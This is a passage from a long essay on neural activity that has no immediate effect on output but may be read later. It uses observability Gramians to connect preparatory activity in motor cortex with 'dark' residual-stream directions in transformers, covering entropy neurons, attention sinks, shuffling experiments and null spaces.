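Engineers call Q the observability Gramian. It measures how much a deviation will affect the target from now on, even if it has no immediate effect. If this measure is zero, the deviation is prospectively null.

For small swings, and with time in suitable units, a pendulum's position p and velocity v obey p′ = v and v′ = −p. Suppose the target receives only the position. In the state (p, v) = (0, 1), the pendulum is moving through the bottom of its swing. Its output is 0, the same as if it were hanging at rest, so velocity is the output-null dimension. But the output then follows sin t and reaches its maximum a quarter of a cycle later. From (1, 0), where the pendulum is released from rest at one side, the output follows cos t. Over one full cycle, the squares of sin t and cos t each integrate to π and their product integrates to zero, so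 Q is π times the identity matrix. A deviation in velocity therefore affects the output over the cycle as much as a deviation of the same size in position, and neither dimension is prospectively null.

We can add a third dimension, z, for the temperature of the pendulum's bob, which we assume is constant and does not affect the swing. Q then has π, π and 0 on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Temperature is null now and at every later time, although a thermometer could measure it. If temperature slightly affected the swing, so that v′ = −p + 0.1z, a deviation of 1 in z would change the output by 0.1(1 − cos t). The squares of this change would add up to 0.03π, which is 3 per cent of the π for position. Prospective nullness is therefore a matter of degree, as ordinary nullness is.

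*Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* (Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin, 2021) distinguishes two ways a deviation can be prospectively null. The circuit may damp the deviation so quickly that almost none of it lasts into the movement. Or the deviation may keep changing the circuit's activity throughout the movement, but in a pattern that always cancels at the output.

Persistent deviations raise a problem for content-by-readout. If any later state of the circuit counts as a reader, then the bob's temperature has a reader, because its later temperature depends on its current one. Almost any lasting activity would then have a reader, and the strong thesis would exclude very little. A natural restriction is that the later state must affect something beyond the circuit, such as the movement. The Gramian includes this restriction because it counts only effects that reach the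 target.

### Which errors in preparation matter

Kao and colleagues used the Gramian to determine which errors in a preparatory state the brain would need to correct. They built a network of 200 model neurons that drives the two joints of a simulated arm through a linear readout. For each of eight reaches, they found a starting state that is null for the readout and from which the network's own dynamics produce the reach. Like the pendulum at the bottom of its swing, these states produce no output at first but a large output later.

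Only about eight of the 200 dimensions had much later effect on the joints. The readout has just two output-potent dimensions, so most of those eight have no immediate effect on its output. Errors in the remaining dimensions hardly affect the arm at any point, so many different starting states lead to the same reach.

The best way to prepare in this model is to feed back a correction based on the current error, weighing the damage the error would do to the movement against the size of the correction. This quickly removes errors that would spoil the reach, while other errors linger and some grow. The network was ready after about 50 milliseconds, before most neurons had settled at their final firing rates. A simpler strategy, a constant input that pulls the network towards the starting state, removes errors in all dimensions at the same rate. Reaches were still badly distorted after 300 milliseconds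 of this input.

This could explain why Ames, Ryu and Shenoy found in 2014 that activity bypasses its usual delay state when a monkey has to reach at once. The activity needs to be right only in the few dimensions that matter, and its position in the others can depend on the length of the delay and what the monkey was doing before. Kao and colleagues also cite evidence that activity enters the same preparatory dimensions before every reach, whether the monkey starts it spontaneously, after a delay or in a hurry.

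The model could also explain why preparation and movement use nearly orthogonal dimensions. Activity during the movement must have prospectively potent components, or the movement would stop. Feedback suppresses fluctuations along those dimensions during preparation, which reduces the overlap between the two periods. The overlap was much larger with the constant input. The separation could therefore be a by-product of correcting errors quickly rather than a way to keep the arm still. In their main simulations, Kao and colleagues did not require the network to keep the arm still, and set the small forces it produced during preparation to zero.

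Experiments on mice support the idea of selective correction. In 2016 Li, Daie, Svoboda and Druckmann briefly silenced premotor cortex on one side of the brain while mice waited to lick left or right. Afterwards, activity recovered in the dimensions that distinguished the two licks, but not in all the others. When they silenced both sides, the activity that distinguished the licks did not recover, so the unsilenced hemisphere seems to have restored it in the first case.

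Kao and colleagues simulated a similar experiment on reaching. After 400 milliseconds of silencing, the network's activity recovered along the dimensions that determine the direction of the reach, and the reaches were accurate. The disturbance persisted in two other sets of dimensions, which by their measure were 729 times and 8 times less potent. They then took the errors that remained just before the movement and shuffled them across neurons. This kept the total error the same size but spread it over all dimensions, and the reaches went wrong. The effect of the leftover error on the reach therefore depended on its direction as well as its size.

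However, correction makes reading harder to detect. If something reads a deviation and removes it before the movement starts, the movement will look as though nothing had read the deviation. The Gramian avoids this problem in the model because it gives the error that would result if the movement began immediately, with no further correction. In a real brain, an experimenter has to disturb the activity so soon before the movement that the brain has no time to correct it.

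### When a network prepares at all

Kao and colleagues assumed that the network receives its instructions before the movement. Schimel, Kao and Hennequin (2024) dropped this assumption in *When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models*. Their model of motor cortex could produce good reaches whether it received inputs before the go signal, after it, or both. They then searched for the inputs that best balanced reaching the target quickly, keeping still beforehand and keeping the inputs small.

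The best inputs began well before the go signal. When the delay was 300 milliseconds or longer, inputs during the delay were about 1.3 times as large as those during the rest of the trial. Even longer delays brought little benefit. The inputs still arrived in the last few hundred milliseconds before the go signal, because the effects of much earlier inputs fade from the network.

Networks of two units show why a null dimension is sometimes worth using. Suppose that a source unit s drives a sink unit k, but not the reverse:

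s′ = −s and k′ = −k + ws.

If the arm reads the sink, the source is output-null. A deviation of 1 in the source produces wte^{−t} in the sink, whose square integrates to w²/4 over time, so preparation in the null dimension can be powerful. If the arm reads the source instead, the sink is output-null. The connections are the same, but activity in the sink never reaches the source, so this null dimension is useless for preparation. In the versions that Schimel and colleagues studied, the ratio of early to late input was about 0.54 when the arm read the sink and close to zero when it read the source.

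In larger networks, two quantities predicted how much preparation was worthwhile. The first, computed from the Gramian, was how strongly activity in the null space affects later output. The second was how easily the network's activity moves along the readout dimensions, since preparing helps less when the output is easy to drive. A formula combining the two explained 93 per cent of the variation among networks left out of the fitting, while either alone explained about a third.

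These results explain why a brain might prepare, but they don't show that real brains prepare for this reason. The simulated controller also knew exactly when the go signal would come, which monkeys in delay tasks usually don't. In *Motor Networks*, a commentary on the work, Churchland suggests that preparation is a special case of a broader strategy in which inputs change activity in motor cortex without yet changing its output, making a later output easier. He expects the same strategy when an animal corrects a movement, cancels it or strings several together.

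### Disturbing preparation and changing the target

If the reach depends on preparatory activity, disturbing that activity should affect the reach. In 2007 Churchland and Shenoy passed electrical currents into premotor cortex while monkeys waited to reach. The currents were too weak to move the arm, but the monkeys started to reach later when the currents came around the time of the go signal. Earlier currents had little effect, presumably because the activity had time to recover. According to *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex*, a delay normally shortens reaction time, and disrupting activity during the delay erases that benefit.

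The monkeys reached late after the disturbance. That paper also mentions the rival view that activity during the delay mainly suppresses movement, but on that view one would expect a disturbance to release the reach early. The experiment is good evidence that something reads the preparatory state before a reach begins. It is weak evidence about which dimensions of that state it reads, because electrical current pushes activity along many dimensions at once, including some that are output-potent.

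Ames, Ryu and Shenoy (2019), in *Simultaneous motor preparation and execution in a last-moment reach correction task*, looked for preparatory activity that the delay could not have caused. On one trial in five, the target jumped after the go signal but before the monkey's hand had moved. If the jump came late, the monkey started reaching towards the old target and had to correct the reach on the way.

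They found the preparatory and movement dimensions from ordinary trials. The preparatory dimensions held about 70 per cent of the variation between reaches during the delay, but only 1 per cent in one monkey and 9 per cent in the other during movement. After a late jump, activity surged in the preparatory dimensions while the arm was already moving, and the surge was larger than the normal difference between the two reaches. If motor cortex had simply moved from the activity for the old reach to the activity for the new one, these dimensions should have stayed nearly quiet, because the two reaches barely differ there by that time.

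The surge makes sense if motor cortex prepares the correction in dimensions that do not interfere with the reach in progress, then passes it to the movement dimensions. It would be hard to explain if activity in the preparatory dimensions were only a by-product of waiting or of holding the arm still. But Ames and colleagues did not disturb the surge, so they could not show that the correction depended on it. They also defined the preparatory dimensions by when they are active, not by a readout to the muscles.

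### Signals for the other arm

Motor cortex on each side of the brain mainly drives the opposite arm, but its neurons are also active when the arm on the same side moves. Ames and Churchland (2019), in *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons*, recorded 1,150 units across both hemispheres while two monkeys turned a pedal with one hand and kept the other still. They scored each muscle and neuron from −1 to 1, where 1 meant that a muscle was active only when its own arm pedalled, or that a neuron was active only when the arm opposite its hemisphere pedalled. The median muscle scored 0.86 in one monkey and 0.98 in the other, while the median neuron scored 0.07 and 0.31 respectively.

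The idle arm stays still because the signals for the two arms occupy nearly orthogonal dimensions. Five dimensions fitted to neural activity while one arm pedalled captured 65 to 69 per cent of the variance when the same arm pedalled under a new condition, but only 2 to 7 per cent when the other arm pedalled. A readout tuned to one arm would ignore most activity related to the other, just as the muscles ignore most preparatory activity.

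The hemisphere that drives the moving arm has an obvious reader, but it is less clear what reads the activity in the other hemisphere. Ames and Churchland could predict the moving arm's muscle activity almost as well from that other hemisphere as from the driving one, even though the muscles receive most of their input from the driving one. The driving hemisphere may use this activity, since a bundle of fibres called the corpus callosum connects the two. The pedalling experiment did not test this, but the silencing experiment in mice makes it more plausible, because in that experiment one hemisphere restored activity in the other.

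### The cerebellum and the spinal cord

Cortex also sends signals to structures, such as the cerebellum, that could read preparatory activity before the muscles respond. In 2018 Gao and colleagues reported that, in mice preparing to lick left or right, disturbing the cerebellum's output during the delay disrupted preparatory activity in the frontal cortex and biased the choice that followed. Silencing the frontal cortex also disrupted preparatory activity in the cerebellum. The cerebellum therefore receives and responds to cortical activity as well as influencing it.

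Prut and Fetz reported in 1999 that some interneurons in the spinal cord change their firing while a monkey waits to move its wrist. They suggested that some of these changes, which resemble activity during the movement, prime the circuit for it, while a general inhibition keeps the priming from reaching the muscles. If they are right and the priming comes from motor cortex, part of the preparatory activity is null for the muscles but potent for cells one step away from them. The priming could also come from other parts of the brain.

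Neither experiment identified which dimensions of cortical activity its target responds to. The cerebellum or the spinal cord might respond to patterns that the muscles ignore, or to the small part of preparatory activity that lies in the muscles' potent dimensions. Distinguishing these possibilities would require estimating a separate readout for each target, as Kaufman and colleagues did for the muscles, and then disturbing cortical activity along that readout's null dimensions.

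### Cursors with a known null space

The null space of a brain-computer interface is known exactly, so researchers can study what the brain does with dimensions that do not move the cursor.

Stavisky and colleagues used such an interface in 2017 to study how motor cortex responds to unexpected visual feedback. They displaced a cursor while a monkey was steering it. The neural response to the displacement appeared first in output-null dimensions and only later in the output-potent ones, where it corrected the cursor's path. With an arm, an error in the estimated weights could have made the early response look null, but this could not happen with the cursor. The order suggests that the null response helps to produce the correction, although both could come from a common input that reaches the potent dimensions later.

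An exact null space can also be useful even if nothing reads the activity in it. *Advancing brain-machine interfaces* points out that when many neurons control a few outputs, most of their independent noise falls in the null space and doesn't affect the outputs. If ten dimensions have equal noise and two of them are potent, only a fifth of the noise variance reaches the cursor. The cursor is steadier because it doesn't respond to noise in the other eight dimensions.

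Hennig and colleagues tested whether activity in null dimensions varies freely whatever the cursor is doing, as it should if those dimensions held only noise. The idea comes from research on muscles, where people tend to control the combinations of muscle activity that affect a task and let the rest vary. In one version, all physically possible null activity was equally likely. In another, the monkey drew its null activity from everything it had produced while using an earlier mapping, regardless of where the cursor was going.

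Neither version predicted the recordings accurately. Predictions that coupled the null activity to the potent activity did better. The researchers made their predictions from activity under one mapping and tested them under another, after the monkey had learned it. The result was the same when they allowed for the possibility that the monkey might have misunderstood the mapping.

The coupling limits how far the brain can use null dimensions for separate computations. It also means that null activity can carry information about the cursor's direction even if nothing uses it. An experimenter could decode the direction from the eight null dimensions simply because their activity accompanies activity in the other two.

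We can know how the cursor reads neural activity without knowing whether anything else reads the null activity. The known readout gives us C for the cursor, but not A, the dynamics of the monkey's brain, so activity that is null for the cursor now may still affect it a moment later. The same neurons also remain connected to the rest of the brain.

### Preparing for what may happen

In most of these experiments, the animal prepares a movement and then makes it. *Sensory expectations shape neural population dynamics in motor circuits* (2025) examines movements triggered or corrected in response to a disturbance to the body, and tests whether humans and monkeys prepare for a disturbance they expect. Renaud reports in *Study reveals brain’s predictive power* that they do, and that this helps them react faster and more accurately.

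Activity of this kind is read only when an outside input arrives. Suppose that z is a preparatory signal, u is the force of a push, and the correction is z × u. Without a push, u is zero and z never affects the arm, but when a push comes, z determines how strongly the arm responds. The Gramian does not capture this dependence because it describes a linear circuit, in which an outside input adds the same amount to the output whatever state the circuit is in. A Gramian calculated for a trial without a push would classify z as prospectively null.

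Churchland similarly proposes that the preparatory state determines both the movement and how the circuit will adjust it in response to sensory feedback. Someone who thinks content depends on readout can still say the signal has content when nothing reads it, just as a vervet's alarm call does when no other monkey hears it, because signals of that type guide responses on other occasions. If content required a reader on each occasion, the signal would have content only when the push arrives, which seems odd for a signal about what to expect.

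Other recent recordings show sensory information in motor cortex without showing what uses it. In *Neural geometry from mixed sensorimotor selectivity for predictive sensorimotor control*, monkeys intercepted moving targets. The target's motion affected most neurons that encoded the coming movement, and seemed to shift the population's state in directions orthogonal to the differences between movements. In *Cortical sculpting of a rhythmic motor program*, mice stepped over obstacles. A preparatory signal tracked how close the obstacle was more tightly than it tracked the step itself. It stayed high when a mouse paused at the obstacle, so it can persist for some time without producing a step. Silencing the cortical area that processes touch from the whiskers did not eliminate the signal. It could represent an intention to step, or it could represent the obstacle, based on sensory information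 that arrives by another route.

### Activity with no known reader

The case for a reader is strongest for the part of preparatory activity that differs between upcoming movements. Motor cortex itself reads this part during the movement, and in mice the opposite hemisphere and the cerebellum appear to use it before the movement begins. This is the activity that made the null-space finding puzzling. If activity counts as read when something uses it a moment later, the strong thesis does not imply that this activity represents nothing.

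The deviations that persisted in the cortex after silencing in mice are the most likely candidates for unread activity. The activity that distinguished the licks recovered while these deviations remained, so they seem to have had little to do with which way the mouse licked. But they might have affected its posture, how soon it licked or what it learned from the trial, and a Gramian calculated for one output cannot rule out effects on others.

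Some tuned activity may have almost no reader. In the simulated silencing experiment, the dimensions that were 8 times less potent than the main ones still varied from reach to reach. An experimenter could use them to help predict the reach, but errors in them did little harm to the movement. If real motor cortex has such dimensions and no other brain area responds to them, they would be much closer than most preparatory activity to the unread difference in the two-neuron example. Nobody has yet shown that a tuned dimension of motor cortex is null for every target at every later time.

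## Transformer directions that the output layer barely reads

The unembedding produces a transformer's logits and is the counterpart of the muscle readout, but researchers can inspect its weights directly, while they have to estimate those of the muscle readout. The unembedding may have no exact null space, so they look at how much each direction in the residual stream changes its output.

### Singular values of the unembedding

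The singular value decomposition splits the unembedding W_U into three matrices:

W_U = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the residual stream. The columns of U are patterns of change across the logits, and Σ holds the singular values. All the columns have length one. Moving the residual stream a distance c along direction **v**ᵢ changes the logits by

cσᵢ**u**ᵢ,

where σᵢ is the singular value of that direction and **u**ᵢ is its pattern. Small singular values therefore mark directions that hardly change the logits.

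Adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a direction that changes the logits can still be null for the probabilities. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, removed this shared component from the unembedding before decomposing it. In the smallest version of the language model GPT-2, the unembedding maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 tokens. The adjusted matrix's singular values drop to nearly zero around index 755, so it maps about a dozen directions almost to zero.

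This is surprising, because the model could have used those directions to tell tokens apart. Part of the explanation may be dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, which tends to make it store information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of a small Pythia model that differed only in whether they had dropout. The version with dropout had lower singular values, and the gap was widest for roughly the ten smallest.

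### Entropy neurons and the final normalisation

Some neurons in GPT-2's last MLP layer write almost exclusively to these directions. Earlier researchers named them entropy neurons because changing their activity has an unusually large effect on the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the tokens. Their output weights are large, and since training penalises large weights, these should have shrunk if they did nothing useful.

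The effect comes from the final normalisation, between the last layer and the unembedding. This step rescales the residual stream to a standard length, so any component that makes the vector longer leaves the other components smaller after rescaling.

Suppose that the residual stream has a visible part of length 3, which the unembedding reads, and a dark part of length 4, which it ignores. The two parts are at right angles, so the total length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the dark part doubles to 8, the total length becomes √(3² + 8²) ≈ 8.54. The normalisation then divides the visible part by 8.54 instead of 5, which multiplies every logit by 0.585. If only two tokens have non-negligible probability and one leads the other by 4 logits, its lead falls to 2.34. It is still the more likely token, but its probability falls from 0.98 to 0.91.

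The size of the effect depends on how long the dark part already is. Raising it from 0 to 1 increases the total length by about 5 per cent, from 3 to 3.16, while raising it from 4 to 5 increases the total length by about 17 per cent, from 5 to 5.83. In this respect the dark part works like the gain in the account of pursuit eye movements, where preparatory activity scales a response that something else drives. A fixed readout matrix cannot represent either effect.

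Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by setting one neuron at a time to its average activity and measuring how much the model's loss changed. The loss is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. They then repeated the test with the normalisation's divisor fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the divisor made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect, and sometimes nearly all of it. About 80 per cent of the entropy neurons' effect on the loss went through the normalisation in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent in Pythia and Gemma.

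One of the GPT-2 neurons becomes more active when a text repeats itself. Models usually predict repeated text with great confidence, and this neuron reduces that confidence. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped its activity from rising above its average, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70 per cent during an artificial repetition and by up to 20 per cent during natural ones. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents much larger losses when the model is confidently wrong.

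If training can give a neuron a function, as natural selection gives traits functions in Millikan's theory, this activity could have content. It helps when the leading prediction is less reliable than the logits imply, so it might represent that condition and be wrong if it occurs when the prediction is reliable. But the final normalisation is affected only by the length of the dark part, the component that the output layer barely reads. Differences in the dark part's direction therefore add no content for the normalisation.

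### What a later layer can do with a dark direction

Whatever the last MLP layer adds at a given position can affect the output only through the final normalisation and the unembedding. Activity from an earlier layer has other possible readers. If we ignore normalisation and treat all the later layers as a single linear map M, the logits are

W_U**h** + W_UM**h**,

where **h** is the residual stream at the earlier layer. If **h** changes along a dark direction, the first term barely changes, but the second can change a great deal.

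Suppose a residual stream has only two coordinates, a and b. The output layer reads only a, but a layer before it adds 2b to a. That layer changes the state (5, 1) to (7, 1) and leaves (5, 0) unchanged. So b is null for the output layer but still changes the value of a that the output layer reads. It affects a at a later layer, much as the pendulum's velocity affects its position at a later time.

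In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) found a case of this in Meta's Llama 2 models. Cancedda called the 5 per cent of directions with the smallest singular values "dark", by analogy with dark matter (256 of 5,120 directions in the 13-billion-parameter model). Some attention heads and MLP layers had weights well suited to writing to these directions. Cancedda guessed that models might use them to keep track of long-range features of a text without disturbing the prediction of the next token.

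These directions turned out to be used mainly for attention sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to fetch still has to attend to something. The spare attention goes to a sink, usually the marker at the very start of the text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early MLP layer adds a very large vector at that position, which lies almost entirely in these directions and stays there until the last few layers remove it. Later heads can use this vector when allocating their attention, and what they copy from it hardly changes the logits.

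Removing the dark part of the residual stream at the first position alone sharply increased the loss. Cancedda also swapped dark parts between texts at matching positions, which left the first position unchanged because its state is the same in every text. This did not raise the loss as sharply. After layer 12, removing the quarter of directions just above the dark space raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74, although the unembedding responds to those directions more strongly. So how strongly the output layer reads a direction is a poor guide to how much removing it raises the loss.

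The attention sink has a clear function, but since its state is the same in every text, it carries no information about the text. deCharms and Zador describe a closely similar case, a neuron that fires steadily to keep a circuit synchronised. By their criteria, the sink is part of the computation but not a representation.

Cancedda also found large dark parts at other positions that many later tokens attended to. Their directions were almost unrelated to that of the dark part at the first position. These positions might also have been sinks, or the dark space might have had another use.

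### Shuffling the dark space

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues report evidence for another use of the dark space in their October 2026 preprint, *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*. They left the first position alone in every experiment to separate any effect from the attention sink there. They mainly studied Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, openly available models with about eight billion parameters each. Both models have 4,096 dimensions in the residual stream, and the dark space takes up 205 of them.

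They first tested copying. Each text consisted of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens again, so a model could predict the second half only by looking back at the first. They swapped the dark parts of the model's activity between different texts at matching positions, in four consecutive layers at a time. In Qwen, swaps starting anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20 reduced copying accuracy almost to zero. The effect was smaller in Llama. When the swaps were made on ordinary text, both models still predicted it nearly as well as before in most layers, and better than a smaller model from the same family.

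This may explain why Cancedda's exchanges seemed to have so little effect. Cancedda measured the average loss on 405 prompts totaling 13,268 tokens, or about 33 per prompt. Prompts this short contain little earlier text for a model to use, and averaging over all tokens could obscure worse performance on the few predictions that depend on it. The models also differed, so this is only one possible explanation.

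In the main experiment, a model read a passage altered to support a false answer. One passage, for example, names Gyanendra of Nepal instead of Paul Hogan as the actor who played Crocodile Dundee. Kuleshova and colleagues measured how often the model gave the passage's answer a higher probability than the answer it would have given without the passage. They used 400 examples each from the NQ-Swap and ConflictQA collections. For comparison, they asked yes-or-no questions about cities, sports and celebrities without any passage, so the model could answer only from what it had learned in training.

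They then shuffled the dark parts among the positions within each text, in layers 20 to 23. Each position kept its own visible part but received another position's dark part, and they rescaled the result to the length of the original vector.

Shuffling anything in the middle of a network is likely to do some harm, so the experiment included a control. It applied the same shuffle to directions from the middle of the unembedding's range of singular values, using enough of them to cause the same loss of accuracy on ordinary text. This took 2,648 directions in Qwen and 1,046 in Llama.

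| Model and test | No change | Middle directions shuffled | Dark directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen, ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Qwen, stored facts | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Llama, NQ-Swap | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Llama, ConflictQA | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Llama, stored facts | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.94 to 1.00 |

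In Qwen, shuffling the dark directions greatly reduced the model's use of the passage but barely affected its recall of stored facts. Shuffling the middle directions, as a control, did nearly the reverse. Together, these results are much stronger evidence than the drop from 0.88 to 0.22 alone, because the control shows that the questions about stored facts were not simply too easy to reveal damage.

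The result for Llama is weaker. Its preference for the passage fell from 0.83 to 0.65 on NQ-Swap, while the control was at 0.87. But neither kind of shuffling affected its recall of stored facts, so we can't tell whether the recall questions were sensitive enough. When Kuleshova and colleagues shuffled layers 16 to 19 instead, the preference for the passage fell further, to 0.54, while the control was at 0.88.

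The effect also grew steadily with the number of dark directions shuffled. In Qwen's layers 20 to 23, the NQ-Swap score was 0.76 with 32 directions, 0.63 with 64, 0.37 with 128 and 0.22 with all 205. The steady decline suggests that the information does not depend on just one or two directions. It also gives no particular reason to set the cutoff at 5 per cent.

When the dark directions are shuffled, the model stops using the passage and appears to fall back on whatever sounds plausible. Kuleshova and colleagues tested this by including a plausible wrong answer that appeared neither in the passage nor in the model's memory. Shuffling made this answer and the stored one more likely by almost the same amount, so the dark space does not seem to suppress stored facts in particular.

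They also scaled the dark part up or down without shuffling it. Both models followed the passage more often when the dark part was larger and less often when it was smaller. In Llama, the gain peaked when the dark part was modestly enlarged and then declined, perhaps because larger changes put the model in states it doesn't normally enter.

### How far the shuffling results go

The unembedding responds weakly to each dark direction in these models, so the dark space is not a null space. In the final layer, the dark part made up 77 per cent of the length of the residual stream in Qwen and 58 per cent in Llama. Because the dark part was so large, it still contributed 11 per cent of the total length of the logits in Qwen and 25 per cent in Llama.

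Some of the disturbance from layers 20 to 23 could therefore have stayed in the residual stream and reached the logits directly, without any later layer reading it. But this should also have affected the answers about stored facts, and in Qwen those answers were hardly affected. The better explanation is that a later layer read the disturbance, though Kuleshova and colleagues did not measure the direct route separately.

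Because of the rescaling step, shuffling the dark part also changed the visible part. Suppose a position has a visible part of length 3 and a dark part of length 4, and the dark part is replaced with one of length 6 from elsewhere. The total length is now 6.71, and shrinking it back to its original 5 reduces the visible part from 3 to 2.24. The control used the same rescaling step, so this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the amount of rescaling may have differed.

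Kuleshova and colleagues suspect that dark directions carry information that guides attention heads, but say they have not worked out how. One possibility is that this information helps heads copy repeated sequences. To continue such a sequence, a head has to find where the current token appeared before and copy the token that followed it. If dark parts help mark which token came before each position, moving them to other positions would make the head attend to the wrong place. The same damage could make it hard to find an answer in a passage.

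The experiment is therefore good evidence that some later part of the network uses the dark space, but it isn't good evidence of what the activity there represents. Shuffling moves everything in the dark part at once, so it might disrupt a record of which word came earlier, a signal about where to look, or a general tendency to rely on the passage. On content-by-readout, these would be different contents, because an attention head using each one would succeed under different conditions.

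Kuleshova and colleagues also found that the dark share of the residual stream's length helps to predict whether a model's answer will stay faithful to its source. On one set of questions, this measure alone scored 0.77 for one model and 0.72 for another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The share in an equal number of middle directions scored 0.57 and 0.50. The dark share could provide a test for unfaithful answers that takes little compute, but it adds little to the shuffling as evidence about whether the model reads these directions, because an experimenter can decode information that the model doesn't use.

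### How narrow the readout is

Guda (2026) makes the broader claim that only a narrow part of the residual stream is closely tied to the next token, and that this part stays about the same size however wide the stream is. The single-author August preprint, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, covers 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters.

Guda starts with the unembedding direction of the token that the model predicts and removes that component from the residual stream. In what remains, Guda finds the directions along which the model's state varies most from prompt to prompt, and then the directions that vary most after those. To count them, Guda uses the participation ratio,

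(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. Two directions with equal variance give a count of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give only 1.22.

In the ten instruction-tuned models, on prompts that called for a one-word answer, the first group had an average count of about 4 and the second about 10.5. The two groups and the prediction direction together make up fewer than 20 dimensions, in residual streams that have between 2,880 and 8,192. The counts did not correlate significantly with the width of the stream.

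Guda's groups depend on how much the model's state varies across a particular set of prompts, not on the singular values of the unembedding. These numbers are therefore better understood as showing how few dimensions a given set of prompts uses heavily than as evidence that the unembedding can resolve fewer than 20. In GPT-2, the unembedding responds appreciably to about 755 dimensions. With open-ended prompts, the average count for the first group rose to 13.6. The remainder is not the same as the dark space, since it may include directions that strongly affect the logits of other tokens.

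Guda also tested whether models depend on the remainder. Scrambling its direction at an early layer, without changing its length, changed the next-token probabilities about 60 times as much as halving its length did. But the remainder contains over 99 per cent of the dimensions, so scrambling it replaces almost the whole state, and the large effect is not very surprising.

Guda rotated one group of directions at a time while the models generated text. Rotating the first group changed the text after an average of 1.17 tokens, compared with 5.63 for the second. Rotating the second group often changed the content that followed but kept the same kind of response. Its delayed effect looks something like that of preparatory activity, which has little immediate effect on the output but shapes what comes later.

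A simpler explanation is that the second rotation may just be a weaker disturbance. It would then change the chosen token only when two candidates are nearly tied, and the model may generate several tokens before that happens. An experiment could separate the two explanations by matching the rotations for their immediate effect on the probabilities and checking whether the delay remains. Even if it does, the delay would not identify what read the activity. That would require examining the weights of the later attention heads and MLP layers, since any of them may respond to a direction that the unembedding ignores.

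## Whether any direction in a transformer goes wholly unread

Showing that nothing in a transformer reads a direction requires checking every later component, not just the unembedding. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with a set of attention heads followed by an MLP layer. Each head has query, key and value weights. The query weights act on the residual stream at the current position, and the key weights act on the streams at that position and all earlier ones. The match between the query and each key determines how much attention that position gets, and the value weights determine what the head copies from it. Each MLP layer has its own input weights. Modern models, as Ferrando and colleagues describe, also normalise the residual stream vector before the attention heads and again before the MLP layer. There is one more normalisation before the unembedding.

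Leaving normalisation aside for now, we can stack all the weights that act on the stream after a given block, including the unembedding, into one tall matrix R. A direction **v** is wholly unread after that block if

R**v** = 0,

which means that **v** lies in the null space of every later reader at once. Each later component then adds to the stream exactly what it would have added anyway. Activity along **v** stays in the stream until the end, where the unembedding ignores it too, so a wholly unread direction is also prospectively null.

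A direction can be read and still have no effect on the output. For example, two heads could respond to it by adding opposite changes that cancel before the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call a direction causally disconnected if setting the activity along it to any value leaves the output unchanged. This definition covers both unread directions and those whose effects cancel.

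### Why the null spaces rarely overlap

In three dimensions, the null space of a reader with a single row of weights is a plane. A second reader with different weights has a different plane, and the two planes share only a line. A third reader will usually respond to activity along that line, so no direction lies in all three null spaces.

The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and the query weights of each head respond to 64 of them. Makelov and colleagues focused on three heads that help the model identify who receives something in a sentence with two names. Together, the query weights of these heads respond to 192 dimensions and do not respond to the other 576. But each block has 12 heads, and 12 times 64 is 768, so the queries in a single block could cover the whole stream.

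Makelov and colleagues checked the residual stream after layer 8, with three blocks remaining. They found no direction in the null space of all later components, or even of all later query weights. Other parts of the model therefore read the 576 dimensions that are null for the three heads.

This check covered only exact null directions at one point in one small model. R may still respond very weakly to some directions there. Fewer components read the activity at later points, and after the last block only the final normalisation and the unembedding do.

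### Unread dimensions inside an MLP layer

An MLP layer in a transformer must have a large null space because it has many more hidden neurons than outputs. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons, and only its output matrix reads them. That matrix turns their activity into 768 numbers, so its rank is at most 768 and at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions of hidden activity are unread. As in motor cortex, these dimensions are patterns across neurons whose effects cancel at the output, rather than idle neurons.

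Activity in these dimensions can still carry information. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the null space of one MLP layer's output matrix along which activity clearly differed depending on which of the two names came first. Changing the activity along this direction alone had no effect on the model's predictions, as the algebra requires. Nobody has yet shown a case like this in motor cortex. (Makelov and colleagues also showed that such a direction can mislead experiments that copy activity from one input to another.)

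Training cannot directly shape this activity for a purpose. It adjusts a model's weights according to the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change. If **g** is the gradient for the MLP layer's output and W is the output matrix, the gradient for the hidden activity is Wᵀ**g**. For any null direction **v**,

**v** · Wᵀ**g** = (W**v**) · **g** = 0.

Activity along **v** therefore never affects the loss, and any activity there is a side effect of changes that training made for other reasons. On a theory like Neander's, such activity has no function and so no content. The exception would be a direction that W read earlier in training, since training changes W too.

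### A constant that LayerNorm removes

GPT-2 normalises its residual stream with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each one and then divides by their standard deviation. The vector (1, 2, 6) has a mean of 3, so subtracting it leaves (−2, −1, 3). Adding 10 to every coordinate gives (11, 12, 16), whose mean is 13, and subtracting that leaves (−2, −1, 3) again. In general,

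LN(**x** + k**1**) = LN(**x**),

where **1** is the vector with a 1 in every coordinate and k is any number.

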